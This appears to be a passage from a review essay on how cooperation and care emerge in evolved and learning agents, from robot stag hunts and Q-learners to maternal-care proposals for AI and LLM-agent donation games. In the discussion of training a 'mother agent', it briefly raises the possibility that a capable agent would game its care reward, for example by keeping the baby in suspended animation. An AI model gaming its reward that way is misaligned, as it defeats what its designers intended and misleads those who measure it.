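The failures among clones are more revealing, because a clone with a mutation for hunting stags always has a partner with the same mutation and doesn't have to wait for other stag hunters to appear. Yet 24 of the 30 clone populations failed to switch. They probably lacked the skill of hunting together. In every cooperative run, the robots evolved to circle around each other as they approached a stag, which kept each in view of the other's forward-facing camera and brought both to the same animal. A robot that prefers stags but can't do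 this will often catch them alone and get nothing. In André and Nolfi's experiment, by contrast, even a clumsy clone could sometimes free its partner, so partial helping had some value. Relatedness can help selection improve an imperfect helpful act, but it helps much less when the act is worthless until it is nearly complete.

Giving robots a reward of 50 for catching a stag alone removed the risk of hunting stags, but in 25 of the 30 runs they caught both kinds of prey alone. Reducing the number of prey worked better, probably because two hunters with few targets often reach the same one by chance and can be rewarded before they have learned to coordinate. With 30 prey, this happened too rarely. Scarcity had the opposite effect in Leibo and colleagues' Gathering game, where agents attacked each other more when apples were scarce. The effect of scarcity on cooperation therefore depends on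 whether agents compete for food or need each other to get it.

### Learners that escape by chance

Learning agents can start cooperating more easily in a payoff-table game, because cooperating is a single action that they will eventually try if they explore. But a lone attempt among defectors earns little, so they soon learn to favour defection. Geng and colleagues' learners came to cooperate anyway, partly because of sampling noise, and the researchers also calculate how quickly the chance of this falls as agents learn from larger batches of experience.

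In their stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag and 1 each if both hunt smaller game. If only one hunts smaller game, that hunter gets 2. When both favour smaller game, the rate at which they switch to stags falls roughly as exp(−B/(16α)), where B is the number of interactions in a batch and α is the learning rate, or how far an estimate moves towards new evidence at each update. With α = 0.1, adding four interactions to the batch makes the switch about 12 times rarer.

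The rate of switching back falls much faster, roughly as exp(−4B/α), so noise is far more likely to move these agents into cooperation than out of it. Estimates fluctuate most for actions the agents rarely try. When both usually hunt smaller game, an exploratory attempt at the stag normally earns 0, but occasionally it coincides with the partner's attempt and earns 4. A few such coincidences in a small batch can make the stag look like the better choice. These formulas assume that exploration is rare and that the learner plays against a copy of itself, so both players switch strategies together. Two separate learners would probably need more luck.

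High starting estimates can help even without exploration. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that in the repeated game, a learner that plays against itself and always chooses the action with the highest estimate can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift if its starting estimates are optimistic enough. Mutual defection yields less than the learner's estimate for it, so that estimate falls below the one for cooperating, which the learner hasn't yet tested. The cooperation that follows can be genuine, since win-stay, lose-shift is stable when agents give enough weight to future rewards.

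A designer can also introduce the first cooperators. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes learners that could use reputations but had to coordinate on what the labels meant. An extra reward, based on how an agent would fare if it met itself, increased cooperation but didn't solve the coordination problem. When the researchers also seeded 5% of the population with agents chosen to promote cooperation, the learners reached at least 90% of the maximum cooperation payoff when b was five times c. A small supply from outside was also enough with André and Nolfi's Reciprocators.

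### Cooperation that nobody has a reason to keep up

Optimistic estimates can also lead learners to help each other when refusing would earn them more. Geng and colleagues' identical learners did this in the donation game with no repetition. With b = 3 and c = 1, the researchers' formula implies that learners exploring 10% of the time favour helping about 97% of the time. At 40% exploration, just below the level where the effect disappears, they favour it about 67% of the time.

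Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, trace this false cooperation to how an ordinary learner updates its estimates: it changes only the one for the action it has just taken. Earlier mathematical models did not show the false cooperation because they effectively assumed that agents update all their estimates at every step. That is a good approximation for batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 interactions, but not for much smaller ones.

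The two groups disagree about how long this false cooperation lasts. In Goll and colleagues' model, it is a long temporary phase that can look stable but eventually ends in mostly mutual defection. In Geng and colleagues' model, it can last indefinitely. One likely reason is how the agents explore. Goll and colleagues' agents choose each action with a probability that varies smoothly with the difference between the actions' estimated values, whereas Geng and colleagues' agents switch abruptly to whichever action has the higher estimate and explore at a fixed rate. Longer training would expose the false cooperation in Goll and colleagues' model but perhaps not in Geng and colleagues'. A more direct test is to replace one learner with an agent that always refuses to cooperate and see whether it earns more.

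Goll and colleagues add that learners may never settle on a fixed policy. With a high enough discount factor, the agents' policies cycled, even in a prisoner's dilemma with no memory of earlier moves.

### Why exploration helps some learners and not others

Two papers from 2026 report opposite effects of exploration on cooperation. If too little exploration can create false cooperation, more of it should reduce cooperation overall, but exploration can also start genuine cooperation.

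Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analyse two learners that play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 while their environment is prosperous. If either refuses to donate, the environment degrades and both earn nothing until it recovers, which takes 20 rounds on average whatever they do. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents on a grid to play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours. All the agents used the same neural network, which learned from their pooled experience. This is called parameter sharing, and it reduces the computation needed to train large populations.

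| | Geng, Chen and colleagues | Weng and Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | Two, each with its own estimates | 900, all using one network |
| b divided by c | 5 | 3.5 to 11, and 5 in several tests |
| Result of refusing to help | The environment degrades for both agents | Neighbours may respond |
| Exploration | Constant, and part of the final behaviour | Decreases in training and is low in tests |
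| Effect of more exploration | Cooperation from any start, then less reliable cooperation | Steadily less cooperation |

The payoffs don't explain the disagreement, because Weng and Lee's game is a donation game in different units, and at the setting they use most often b is five times c, as in the other paper. The consequences of refusing matter more. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first paper's equations imply that cooperating is the better choice in the prosperous state once both agents cooperate more than about 48% of the time, and agents that act at random cooperate 50% of the time. Exploration therefore only has to weaken a strong habit of defecting before the value of a prosperous environment can make cooperation the better choice.

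In these equations, a parameter η sets how strongly agents favour randomness. If one action is worth 3 units more than the other, an agent chooses it more than 99% of the time when η is 0.5, 88% when η is 1.5 and 63% when η is 5.5. With η at 0.5, only about half of the possible starting policies led to cooperation, and agents that began with a strong preference for defecting kept it. With η at 1.5, every starting policy led to cooperation. Higher values of η made agents less reliable cooperators, since randomness weakens a preference for cooperating as much as one for defecting.

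Weng and Lee's grid had no environment that defection could damage. Agents could see their own and their neighbours' previous moves, so they could in principle reciprocate. But an agent that refused to help because one neighbour had defected also withheld help from the other three. Weng and Lee blame the shared network, which has to learn from 900 agents whose exploration keeps changing each other's surroundings. As exploration increased, the difference between the network's estimates for cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero.

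Weng and Lee tested this explanation by dividing the agents into ten groups with separate networks. Cooperation then held up better at high levels of exploration, but it started much lower. They had counted cooperation below 55% as a collapse for the single network, and had to lower that threshold to 15% for the groups. Sharing a network may therefore have produced some of the cooperation that exploration later destroyed. When one network controls every agent, a change in its estimates changes how they all behave at once, much as it does for the identical learners in the false cooperation described above. Weng and Lee didn't report whether a single agent could have earned more by defecting, which would have tested this possibility.

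Another of Weng and Lee's experiments fits this suspicion less well. When they told the network both the current level of exploration and how far training had progressed, cooperation no longer fell with exploration and even rose slightly, so missing information was at least part of the problem. They also report that the decline persists when agents always choose the action with the higher estimate, which would rule out random moves during the test as its cause. However, they say they did this by setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 1. By their formula, that makes choices more random than the 0.1 used in their main tests, so the main tests are better evidence.

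Training a separate network for each agent on the same grid, with and without an environment that defection degrades, would show how much of the disagreement comes from sharing a network and how much from the consequences of defecting. Even then, the result would apply only to games where cooperating is a single action. Geng and colleagues point out that complex tasks require coordinated sequences of actions, and that adding randomness to each move may disrupt these sequences instead of helping agents discover them. For example, two robots choosing wheel speeds at random would rarely circle each other all the way to a stag.

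## Caring for a partner who cannot repay

The robots that hunted stags or freed each other had partners that could do their share of the work, but a newborn can't, and a parent that feeds it may never get anything back. Gopnik (2023), in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy*, argues that care usually emerges in close personal relationships and doesn't fit "social contract" accounts of cooperation, in which people cooperate because it benefits each of them.

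Suppose that, in the donation game, helping lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and gives its partner 3, but the partner is weak and can return help worth only 0.75. The agent then loses 0.25 in each round of mutual help, so reciprocity cannot sustain helping at any discount factor, even if the partner returns every favour and stops for good after one refusal. But if the agent values each unit of its partner's payoff at more than a third of a unit of its own, as Rosseau and colleagues' learners did with similar enough partners, it will prefer to help even when the partner returns nothing. Under selection, relatedness can take the place of this concern for the partner.

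Care can therefore evolve without much of what exchange requires. The helper doesn't have to remember how its partner behaved, know its reputation or be able to punish it, and the partner doesn't have to understand any of this. But the helper needs a stake in the partner's survival, a cue that the partner is in need, and the ability to help. The partner has to depend on the help, because otherwise the benefit b is small. The partner also must not be too easy to replace. If a parent can save an infant with 5 units of food but raise a new one to the same age with 4, selection favours letting the first one die.

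A stake in a partner's welfare isn't enough if the agent lacks the ability to protect it. One commenter on *Recreating the caring drive* gives the example of ducks, which will confront people to defend their young but also lead them over sewer grates, where the ducklings fall through.

### Training a mother agent

In that post, Catnee starts from the complexity of maternal care. A mother has to identify her baby, keep track of it, foresee dangers and infer its needs. Catnee suspects that mothers repeatedly evolved a general motive because the situations they face vary too much for fixed routines. If so, gradient descent (the standard way to train a neural network, by many small adjustments that improve its score) might produce something similar.

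Training would have two stages. In the first, an agent would earn reward for its own survival in a varied world with other agents. In the second, a "baby" that is slower and less healthy than the agent would appear beside it, and the agent's whole reward would depend on how long the baby survived. The baby might gradually become more capable. Catnee also suggests a chain, in which each agent earns reward for every moment its successor is alive.

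If the mother behaved as if she cared, researchers would look for the parts of her network that produce the behaviour, damage them, change the environment, and try to redirect the care towards a different baby. They would also look for an "off switch", since evolution has tuned real parents to give up on some offspring. Catnee expects training to produce a switch only if the mother has a chance of another baby. Finally, researchers would rebuild the mechanism from scratch in an AI system that cares about people.

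The reward gives the mother a stake in the baby, so the experiment couldn't show whether concern for a baby arises without one. It could show whether the mother learns a general tendency to look after the baby or a set of tricks for earning the reward. Catnee expects a very capable agent to exploit the measure, for example by keeping the baby in something like suspended animation, and hopes that a less capable one would find a simpler solution first.

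The commenter who had asked about helping a friend agreed that studying such an agent would be better than hoping that a simulated society produces a caring AI, but doubted that it was practical. Training one sufficiently intelligent agent for one lifetime might take weeks or months, and at one week each, a thousand successive generations would take about 19 years. The simulation might also need several attempts. The commenter expected human-level AI to exist already, or be very close, by the time anyone could run even one such lifetime, so the results would come too late. The commenter acknowledged that these objections might depend on their unusual views about how such AI will work.

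Catnee conceded that the project is a dead end if an interesting caring drive needs agents that advanced, but thought agents of roughly current ability might be enough. In the post, Catnee puts the minimum at about the level of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, because Catnee doubts that an agent without a model of the world could care in unfamiliar situations. The objection about generations is weaker than it looks, since the mother would learn by gradient descent from a reward for the baby's survival, without waiting for selection. The objection about timing depends on how much intelligence general care requires, which neither of them could establish.

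They also disagreed about what produces human parental care. The commenter thinks that infant care relies on simple preferences, such as disliking the sound of crying and enjoying the smell of one's own baby, and that parents learn most of the rest from their culture. Those preferences might not generalise well to a superintelligent agent. Catnee replied that simple rules should fail badly in the modern world, whereas parents make intricate decisions for some 25 years, often accepting tears now for later happiness. Their mistakes usually come from a lack of ability, not of good intentions. The commenter didn't see why the simple preferences would fail. This seems right, because a parent with a few simple preferences, general intelligence and a culture to learn from could also provide elaborate care. We therefore can't tell from the success of modern parents whether the commenter or Catnee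 is correct.

Another objection was that cues can direct care to the wrong target. People can satisfy the desire to care for small creatures with pets, and better technology could create substitutes more appealing than children. Catnee answered that a loving mother would rarely abandon her child for a cuter toy. The commenter replied that people also become very attached to pets, and that "parents can have favorite children", but the favorites won't be the human ones. They also thought it would be easier to train caring behaviour directly. Catnee objected that effective care may not look like care, as when a mother leaves her baby in an enclosed space and guards the only entrance.

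According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has similarly argued since August 2025 for giving AI "maternal instincts". The paper proposes that a machine should first be a child and learn a disposition to care that its own reward can't later override. Catnee's first critic preferred to write a caring drive directly into an AI's code, but according to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, nobody has yet worked out what code would produce good prosocial motives.

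### When parental care evolves

None of these proposals explains how care could start without a designer who wants it. *What are the benefits of parental care?* states the general rule that care should evolve when its benefits to the parent's fitness outweigh its drawbacks, such as a lower chance of surviving or breeding again.

*The origin of parental care in relation to male and female life history* models populations that start with no care. Care by the mother, the father or both is most likely to originate when eggs often die, adults often die, and juveniles usually survive. The first two conditions arise partly because neither egg survival nor adult mortality can exceed 100%. If 90% of eggs survive unattended, care can save at most the other 10%, but if only 10% survive, it can save up to 90%. Similarly, if 80% of adults die in a given period without caring, caring can raise adult mortality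 by at most 20 percentage points. High juvenile survival presumably helps because an egg saved by care is then more likely to become an adult.

Parental care can start under different conditions from those that maintain it. *Population-Level Density Dependence Influences the Origin and Maintenance of Parental Care* explains that the first carers compete mostly with parents that give no care, but later carers also compete with each other.

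Some simulations assume care instead of letting it evolve. In *On age-specific selection and extensive lifespan beyond menopause* (2019), having a living mother automatically cuts a dependent infant's death rate tenfold, while the agents' rates of survival and reproduction evolve. This can show how maternal care affects the evolution of lifespan, but not why a mother would provide it.

Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, let the care itself evolve. Up to 2,500 agents lived on a 100-by-100 grid where plants grew at random. The researchers gave the agents no fitness score. An agent died when its energy fell below 0, and it could reproduce once it had 85 units. Its offspring received a copy of its neural network with small random changes, and an agent's network did not change during its life.

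Eating a plant gave an adult 20 units of energy. An agent could also feed the agent directly in front of it, which transferred one plant's worth of energy from the feeder. Agents could see which nearby agents were infants (younger than 100 steps) and which were their own offspring. They had no memory and could not recognise their parents, so a parent couldn't rely on a grown child to feed it in return.

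Since parent and child had nearly identical networks, Taylor-Davies and colleagues treated their relatedness as close to 1. By Hamilton's rule, feeding should then spread whenever food would add more to the infant's fitness than to the parent's. To vary this difference, they handicapped infants by giving them less energy from each plant, making them fail more often when they tried to eat, or making them fail more often when they tried to move. Each setting had 20 runs of 500,000 steps.

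Feeding evolved, and it was more common in runs where being fed extended an infant's life by more. Across all the runs, this benefit accounted for about 25% of the variation in the logarithm of the amount of feeding. Parents also fed their own offspring more selectively when the benefit was larger, but the benefit accounted for only 12% of the variation in selectivity. Selectivity was the share of feedings that went to the feeder's offspring minus the share of encounters in which an agent was facing its offspring. Without this subtraction, parents would have looked selective just because slow infants stayed near them. Selectivity accounted for 71% of the variation in the amount of feeding, much more than the benefit did.

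The estimate of the benefit compares the lifespans of infants that agents fed with those of infants that nobody fed. But an infant that dies early has less time to be fed, so fed infants would live longer on average even if the food did nothing for them. There is separate evidence that the handicaps made help more valuable. In runs where feeding was impossible, fewer infants survived under the handicaps, though the trend was uneven.

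In further runs, the researchers removed the marker that identified an agent's own offspring, or placed newborns at random locations. Both changes weakened the relationship between benefit and feeding, but scattering the newborns had a considerably larger effect. As on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, being nearby was useful evidence of kinship.

These parents could also replace an infant fairly easily. A birth took 30 units from the parent and produced a newborn with 65, while a single feeding took 20 units plus 1 for the action. Feeding evolved anyway, so an infant doesn't have to be irreplaceable for care to arise. However, the population limit may sometimes have prevented a parent from having another, and no run varied how many units a birth required.

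### Sharing another agent's hunger

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, added concern for a partner to the reward of learning agents, whereas Taylor-Davies and colleagues built in neither concern for the infant nor a reward for feeding. Yoshida and Man's agents tried to keep an internal state such as energy within a healthy range (homeostasis). Each agent had a "drive" that grew as its energy moved away from the ideal level, and the agent earned reward when its drive fell.

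The simplest experiment imitates a study of capuchin monkeys that shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, controls all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. An agent with high energy has a 10% chance at each step of dropping to low energy unless it is fed, and an agent with low energy stays that way until fed. The episode ends if either agent has low energy for ten steps in a row.

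The researchers compared four versions. In the first, the Possessor responded only to its own energy. In the second, it could also observe the Partner's energy, which the researchers call cognitive empathy. In the third, it couldn't observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive was added to its own, which they call affective empathy. The fourth had both kinds of empathy.

Under the paper's formula, an agent's drive is about 2.94 higher when its energy is low than when it is high. Suppose the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low. With the coupling, passing food lowers the Possessor's combined drive by half of 2.94, or 1.47. Passing also carries a 10% risk that the Possessor's own energy falls, which adds 0.29 on average. Looking one step ahead, passing is clearly better. Without the coupling, passing brings only the risk, so the Possessor does better to eat at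 every step.

Even after training, a Possessor with no empathy or only cognitive empathy rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short. With the coupling, both agents usually survived for a long time. A coupled Possessor that couldn't observe its Partner passed food often and indiscriminately, while one that could observe its Partner passed food mainly when the Partner's energy was low. Coupling was therefore enough to produce help, but adding observation matched the help much better to the Partner's needs.

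The same pattern appeared in two larger environments. In one, the Possessor had to carry food along a line of five positions. In the other, both agents moved around a field, and either could have an accident that left it unable to move until its partner fed it. Selfish agents could in principle have gained from reciprocity there, since either might need rescuing later, but much like André and Nolfi's robots, they didn't learn to help.

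The experiment shows that information about a partner's need doesn't give an agent a motive to help, but it doesn't show that coupling the agent's drive to its partner's is the only possible motive. The Possessor is rewarded for reducing a drive, not for staying alive, so when it is comfortable it loses nothing if the Partner's death ends the episode. If it had earned a reward for every step of the episode, it would have had a selfish reason to keep the Partner alive.

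Real parents can't read an infant's internal state directly, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy and were visible to other agents. The Possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression, then applied the same decoder to the Partner's expression. The table gives mean survival time in steps over 20 runs in the five-position environment, with 95% confidence intervals.

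| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's expression, no coupling | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Partner's decoded energy, no coupling | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Coupled agents survived several times as long as the others, and training the decoder generally helped. Coupling was useful even with an untrained decoder, which assigns random meanings to expressions. Perhaps some random decoders happened to give readings that rose and fell with hunger, which would also explain the very wide intervals, but Yoshida and Man leave the question open. Their method assumes that both agents express hunger in the same way, so a helper could misread a partner with a different kind of body.

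*Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) models a different gap between parent and infant. The parent knows that eating fills a stomach but not whether the infant is hungry. The infant can sense its own discomfort but doesn't know whether food or a blanket would relieve it. Each has to learn the rest by interacting with the other. Care may therefore need some communication, though an infant's cry can inform the parent even if the infant doesn't intend it to.

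*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) cites Yoshida and Man's result to support its argument that care can grow out of having a vulnerable body. It also describes agents that try to keep as many future actions and states open as possible. When such an agent's representation included the states of a "pet", the agent gave up some of its own freedom to let the pet move about more, even though it had no explicit objective to help. But a designer chose to include the pet's states among those the agent kept open, which is another way to build in concern.

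Designers have also given learners an aversion to inequality, as in the method that Wang and colleagues compared with their evolved rewards. Suppose an agent has 4 units, its partner has 1, and the agent's score is its own units minus 0.6 for every unit by which it is ahead. It scores 2.2 if it keeps everything and 2.4 if it gives 1 unit away, so it shares. If both have 1 unit, however, giving anything away only creates inequality. Such an aversion can explain why an agent shares with a poorer peer, but not why a hungry parent gives its last food to an equally hungry child. A large enough weight on the partner's payoff can explain both.

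### Testing for a motive

An agent that helps because it values its partner's welfare can behave exactly like one that helps because it expects something in return. A researcher can try to tell them apart by changing who receives the help, removing what the helper gets back, hiding the helper's actions from others, or making one agent much stronger. None of the experiments above applied all of these tests to agents that had already learned or evolved to care, but their designs rule out some explanations for the helping.

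Changing the recipient shows what the care is aimed at. Taylor-Davies and colleagues did this only indirectly, by removing the offspring marker from the start and letting a new population evolve. Their experiment shows what care needed in order to evolve, but not how an evolved parent would treat a different infant. They could have tested that by putting an evolved parent's offspring marker on a stranger's infant. The parent would probably have fed the infant, at least if its network relied on the marker, because it had no other direct evidence of parentage. Its care would then be real help triggered by a cue, much as critics of the caring drive feared.

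Removing the payoff could mean removing either repayment or the agent's concern for its partner. In Yoshida and Man's first two environments, the Possessor helped even though the Partner could never give anything back. Setting the coupling weight to zero would remove the concern, but it would have no immediate effect on a trained agent. The agent's network doesn't receive the reward as an input, so the agent would keep passing food until further training changed its behaviour. Its continued help would be a habit and wouldn't show that it still had anything to gain. The feeding parents are an even clearer case, since they couldn't learn at all and would go on feeding an infant with no chance of survival.

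Hiding the helper matters when helpers benefit from being seen. *Social drives 1* describes an "Approval Reward" that makes people want credit for helping their friends. Someone who helped only for approval might stop when nobody could find out, as would the learners in Geng and colleagues' reputation model if their partners rarely saw their records. Neither the coupled agents nor the feeding parents had a reputation, so approval can't explain what they did. It would be a plausible explanation in a richer simulation where mothers live among agents that remember how they behave.

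### Care and unequal power

The remaining test makes one side far stronger than the other. The same imbalance underlies an objection to copying human social instincts. Cameron Berg's *Alignment via prosocial brain algorithms* proposes that researchers identify the computations behind human prosocial behaviour and build a refined version of them into advanced AI. A commenter whom Berg addresses as Joe asked whether human values take their current form, and remain stable, only because people evolved and live among many others of roughly equal power.

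Berg hadn't thought much about the question, but he thought the prediction would be that prosocial behaviour is less stable where power is very unequal. He compared this to how strategies such as generous tit-for-tat do badly in conditions that are harsh on "suckers". Others in the discussion argued this more strongly. One cited the saying that power corrupts, and argued that people are prosocial partly because others keep them in check. Another pointed to how humans treat animals that aren't pets.

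In the post, Berg responds to a related worry, that human values might become dangerous in a superintelligent agent. Berg argues that an agent's goals and intelligence can vary independently, and that more intelligent people are not noticeably less prosocial. A commenter replied that this is only weak evidence, because people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between people and a superintelligent agent. The evidence also concerns intelligence more than power, since even a very intelligent person lives among others who can retaliate.

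A better reply is that some prosocial behaviour survives great inequality. The commenter who said that people keep each other in check later decided that this was only partly true, because some rulers are benevolent, though not reliably. Parents are a stronger example, since a newborn has almost no power over them. The objection therefore applies much more to exchange than to care. An agent that helps only because its partner can repay or punish it has no reason to help once the partner is too weak to do either. But if the agent has a stake in its partner's welfare, the partner's weakness can make help more valuable.

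Yoshida and Man's Possessor already had complete control of the food. It shared the food when there was coupling and otherwise let the Partner starve, so the imbalance of power didn't prevent care. But this was a mild test, because the Possessor couldn't profit by harming the Partner. A weight on another's payoff that is high enough to make an agent share may be too low to stop it from stealing. For example, suppose the Possessor valued the Partner's payoff at half its own and could take food from the Partner worth 1 unit to each of them. It would gain 1 and lose 0.5, so it would take the food.

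Homeostatic agents have some protection against this because their needs are limited. In the environment with five positions, an agent's drive is the square of its energy's distance from an ideal of 0. If an agent at −0.1 took 0.1 units from a partner at −0.4, its own drive would fall by 0.01, but the partner's would rise by 0.09. Even if the agent gave the partner's drive only half the weight of its own, that rise would count for 0.045, so the theft would leave the agent worse off. If the agent's appetite had no limit, it would keep gaining by taking more, and greater power would give it more opportunities to take.

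A commenter on Berg's post proposed an experiment that could test this. Researchers would train agents with very different amounts of computing power together and measure how stable their prosocial behaviour is. They could then adjust the strength of the agents' social instincts to see what keeps the behaviour stable. The stronger agents would also need something to gain by exploiting the weaker ones, since otherwise their restraint would be little evidence that they cared.

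## Populations of language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far started with random networks or a short list of strategies. An agent built on a large language model, a network trained to continue text, can already use a human language. Its training text is full of promises, gossip and rules of fairness, and its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) cites an experiment in which the model GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of single prisoner's dilemmas, nearly twice as often as people do. A population of such agents can show which conditions bring out cooperation that the model is already capable of, and whether selection then preserves it, but not how cooperation arises from nothing.

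Another difference is that selection acts on the text agents receive, such as a strategy or a description of their character. This text survives, spreads and changes, while the model's connection strengths stay fixed. Agents built on the same model therefore differ only in their text.

### Play, survival and advice

Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) applies this kind of selection to a donation game. Twelve agents built on the same model read the rules, and each writes a one-sentence strategy. Every agent starts with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, the agents pair up, and one agent in each pair decides how much of its stock to give to the other, which receives twice that amount. The agents then swap roles and change partners. After the last round, the six agents with the most units survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores,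 adapt those strategies into their own, and join the survivors for the next game. The experiment lasts ten generations.

No two agents meet twice within a game, so a recipient can't repay its donor. The donor sees what share of its stock the recipient gave away in the previous round. It also sees what share the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and the same for that partner's partner one round earlier. Giving can therefore benefit the giver only through its reputation. The agents don't know how many rounds there will be.

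In this game, small differences in generosity quickly compound into large differences in score, because each recipient is a donor in the next round. If all the agents always give everything, they finish with 30,720 units on average. If they all give 60%, the average is about 930, and if they all give half, it is about 390.

| Model | Average score over ten generations | Opening donation in a sampled strategy, first and tenth generation |
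|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three of five runs | 40%, then 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Varied, with several rises followed by crashes | No number given |
| GPT-4o | Fell in all five runs | 20%, then 6% |

In the three successful Claude runs, agents in the first generation gave away 50%, 53% and 54% on average. In the two failures they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population needs a minimum level of initial generosity. Similarly, André and Nolfi's reciprocating robots did well only once they were common enough. Five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

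When donors could also punish recipients, by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's, more of the Claude runs improved. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up with far fewer units, while GPT-4o's results hardly changed. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters, so if punishment helped them, it did so mostly as a threat.

The agents sent no messages during play, but they needed information about each other. When donors saw only the recipient's last donation, cooperation increased less among Claude agents, and the small increase among Gemini agents disappeared. The experimenters supplied this record automatically, so it did not depend on honest reporting by the agents.

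Reciprocity didn't have to evolve either. Before any selection took place, the sampled Claude strategy from the first generation already matched its donations to the average of the last three in the recipient's chain. By the tenth generation, the strategies had more conditions and different numbers, but the basic idea was the same.

### How much selection contributes

Donations could rise over the generations even without selection. Newcomers rewrite the advice they read, and a model that tends to make it a little more generous would raise donations each generation. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

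A run in which survival is random would test it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, although their agents solved arithmetic problems and had no opportunity to cooperate. Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with instructions rewritten from those of a successful agent. When agents were fined for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. When they paid for each token (a word or piece of a word) that they wrote, they wrote less, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%.

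With random survival, accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to show why the control matters. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the control, so selection had its own effect, even though the agents never learned the payment rule, received no feedback and had no memory. Selection on text can therefore change behaviour without any agent planning the change. The donation game still needs a random-survival control.

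In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested selection with newer models in a mixed population. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies under either collective instructions (such as "altruistic") or selfish ones (such as "opportunistic"), and then turn each strategy into a program. A simulated population of 512 users chose among the six combinations of model and instruction, and tended to copy users whose programs earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the game's lowest possible total payoff and 100% at its highest.

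| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster if half contribute | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. If half the users choose collective instructions, one in 16 random groups of four consists entirely of such users, while a group of 64 practically never does. But the experiment doesn't separate group selection from the effect of group size on incentives. The multiplication factor M in the public goods game was 2 throughout, so a contributor got back half of each unit contributed in a group of four and only about 3% in a group of 64.

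A program with selfish instructions didn't always behave selfishly. In the resource game with groups of four, 41% of users ended up with Gemini and selfish instructions, but welfare was still 91% because Gemini's strategies preserved the resource in small groups whatever its instructions.

### Moral dispositions among hunter-gatherers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues also assigned dispositions to their agents, but let those dispositions spread through births and deaths (*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, Association for Computational Linguistics conference, 2026). The agents, built on GPT-5-mini, lived in a simulated prehistoric society. They lost health over time and regained it by collecting plants, which was safe, or by hunting animals, which was more rewarding but dangerous to do alone. They could also give health to each other, talk, rob, fight and reproduce.

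Each run began with eight agents, two of each moral type. Universal agents helped everyone. Reciprocal agents helped those who showed similar concern for others. Kin-focused agents helped only relatives, and selfish agents helped nobody, including their own children. Offspring inherited their parents' type without mutation. Before acting, each agent checked that its plan fit its type.

In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents could see each other's types, and each step allowed two rounds of talking and sharing before anyone acted. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions. The table shows, for each type, the number of runs in which at least one agent was alive at step 80. Several types could survive in the same run.

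| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk and sharing | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Kin-focused agents did best in the baseline. According to Zhou and colleagues, these agents benefited from the universal agents' help and from group hunts while spending their surplus on their own families. With only one round of talk, they often couldn't get a firm commitment from a partner before a hunt, so they didn't join. Universal and reciprocal agents joined hunts more readily. When types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperators for selfish agents. Universal agents couldn't make this error because they helped everyone. Selfish agents sometimes attacked each other as rivals.

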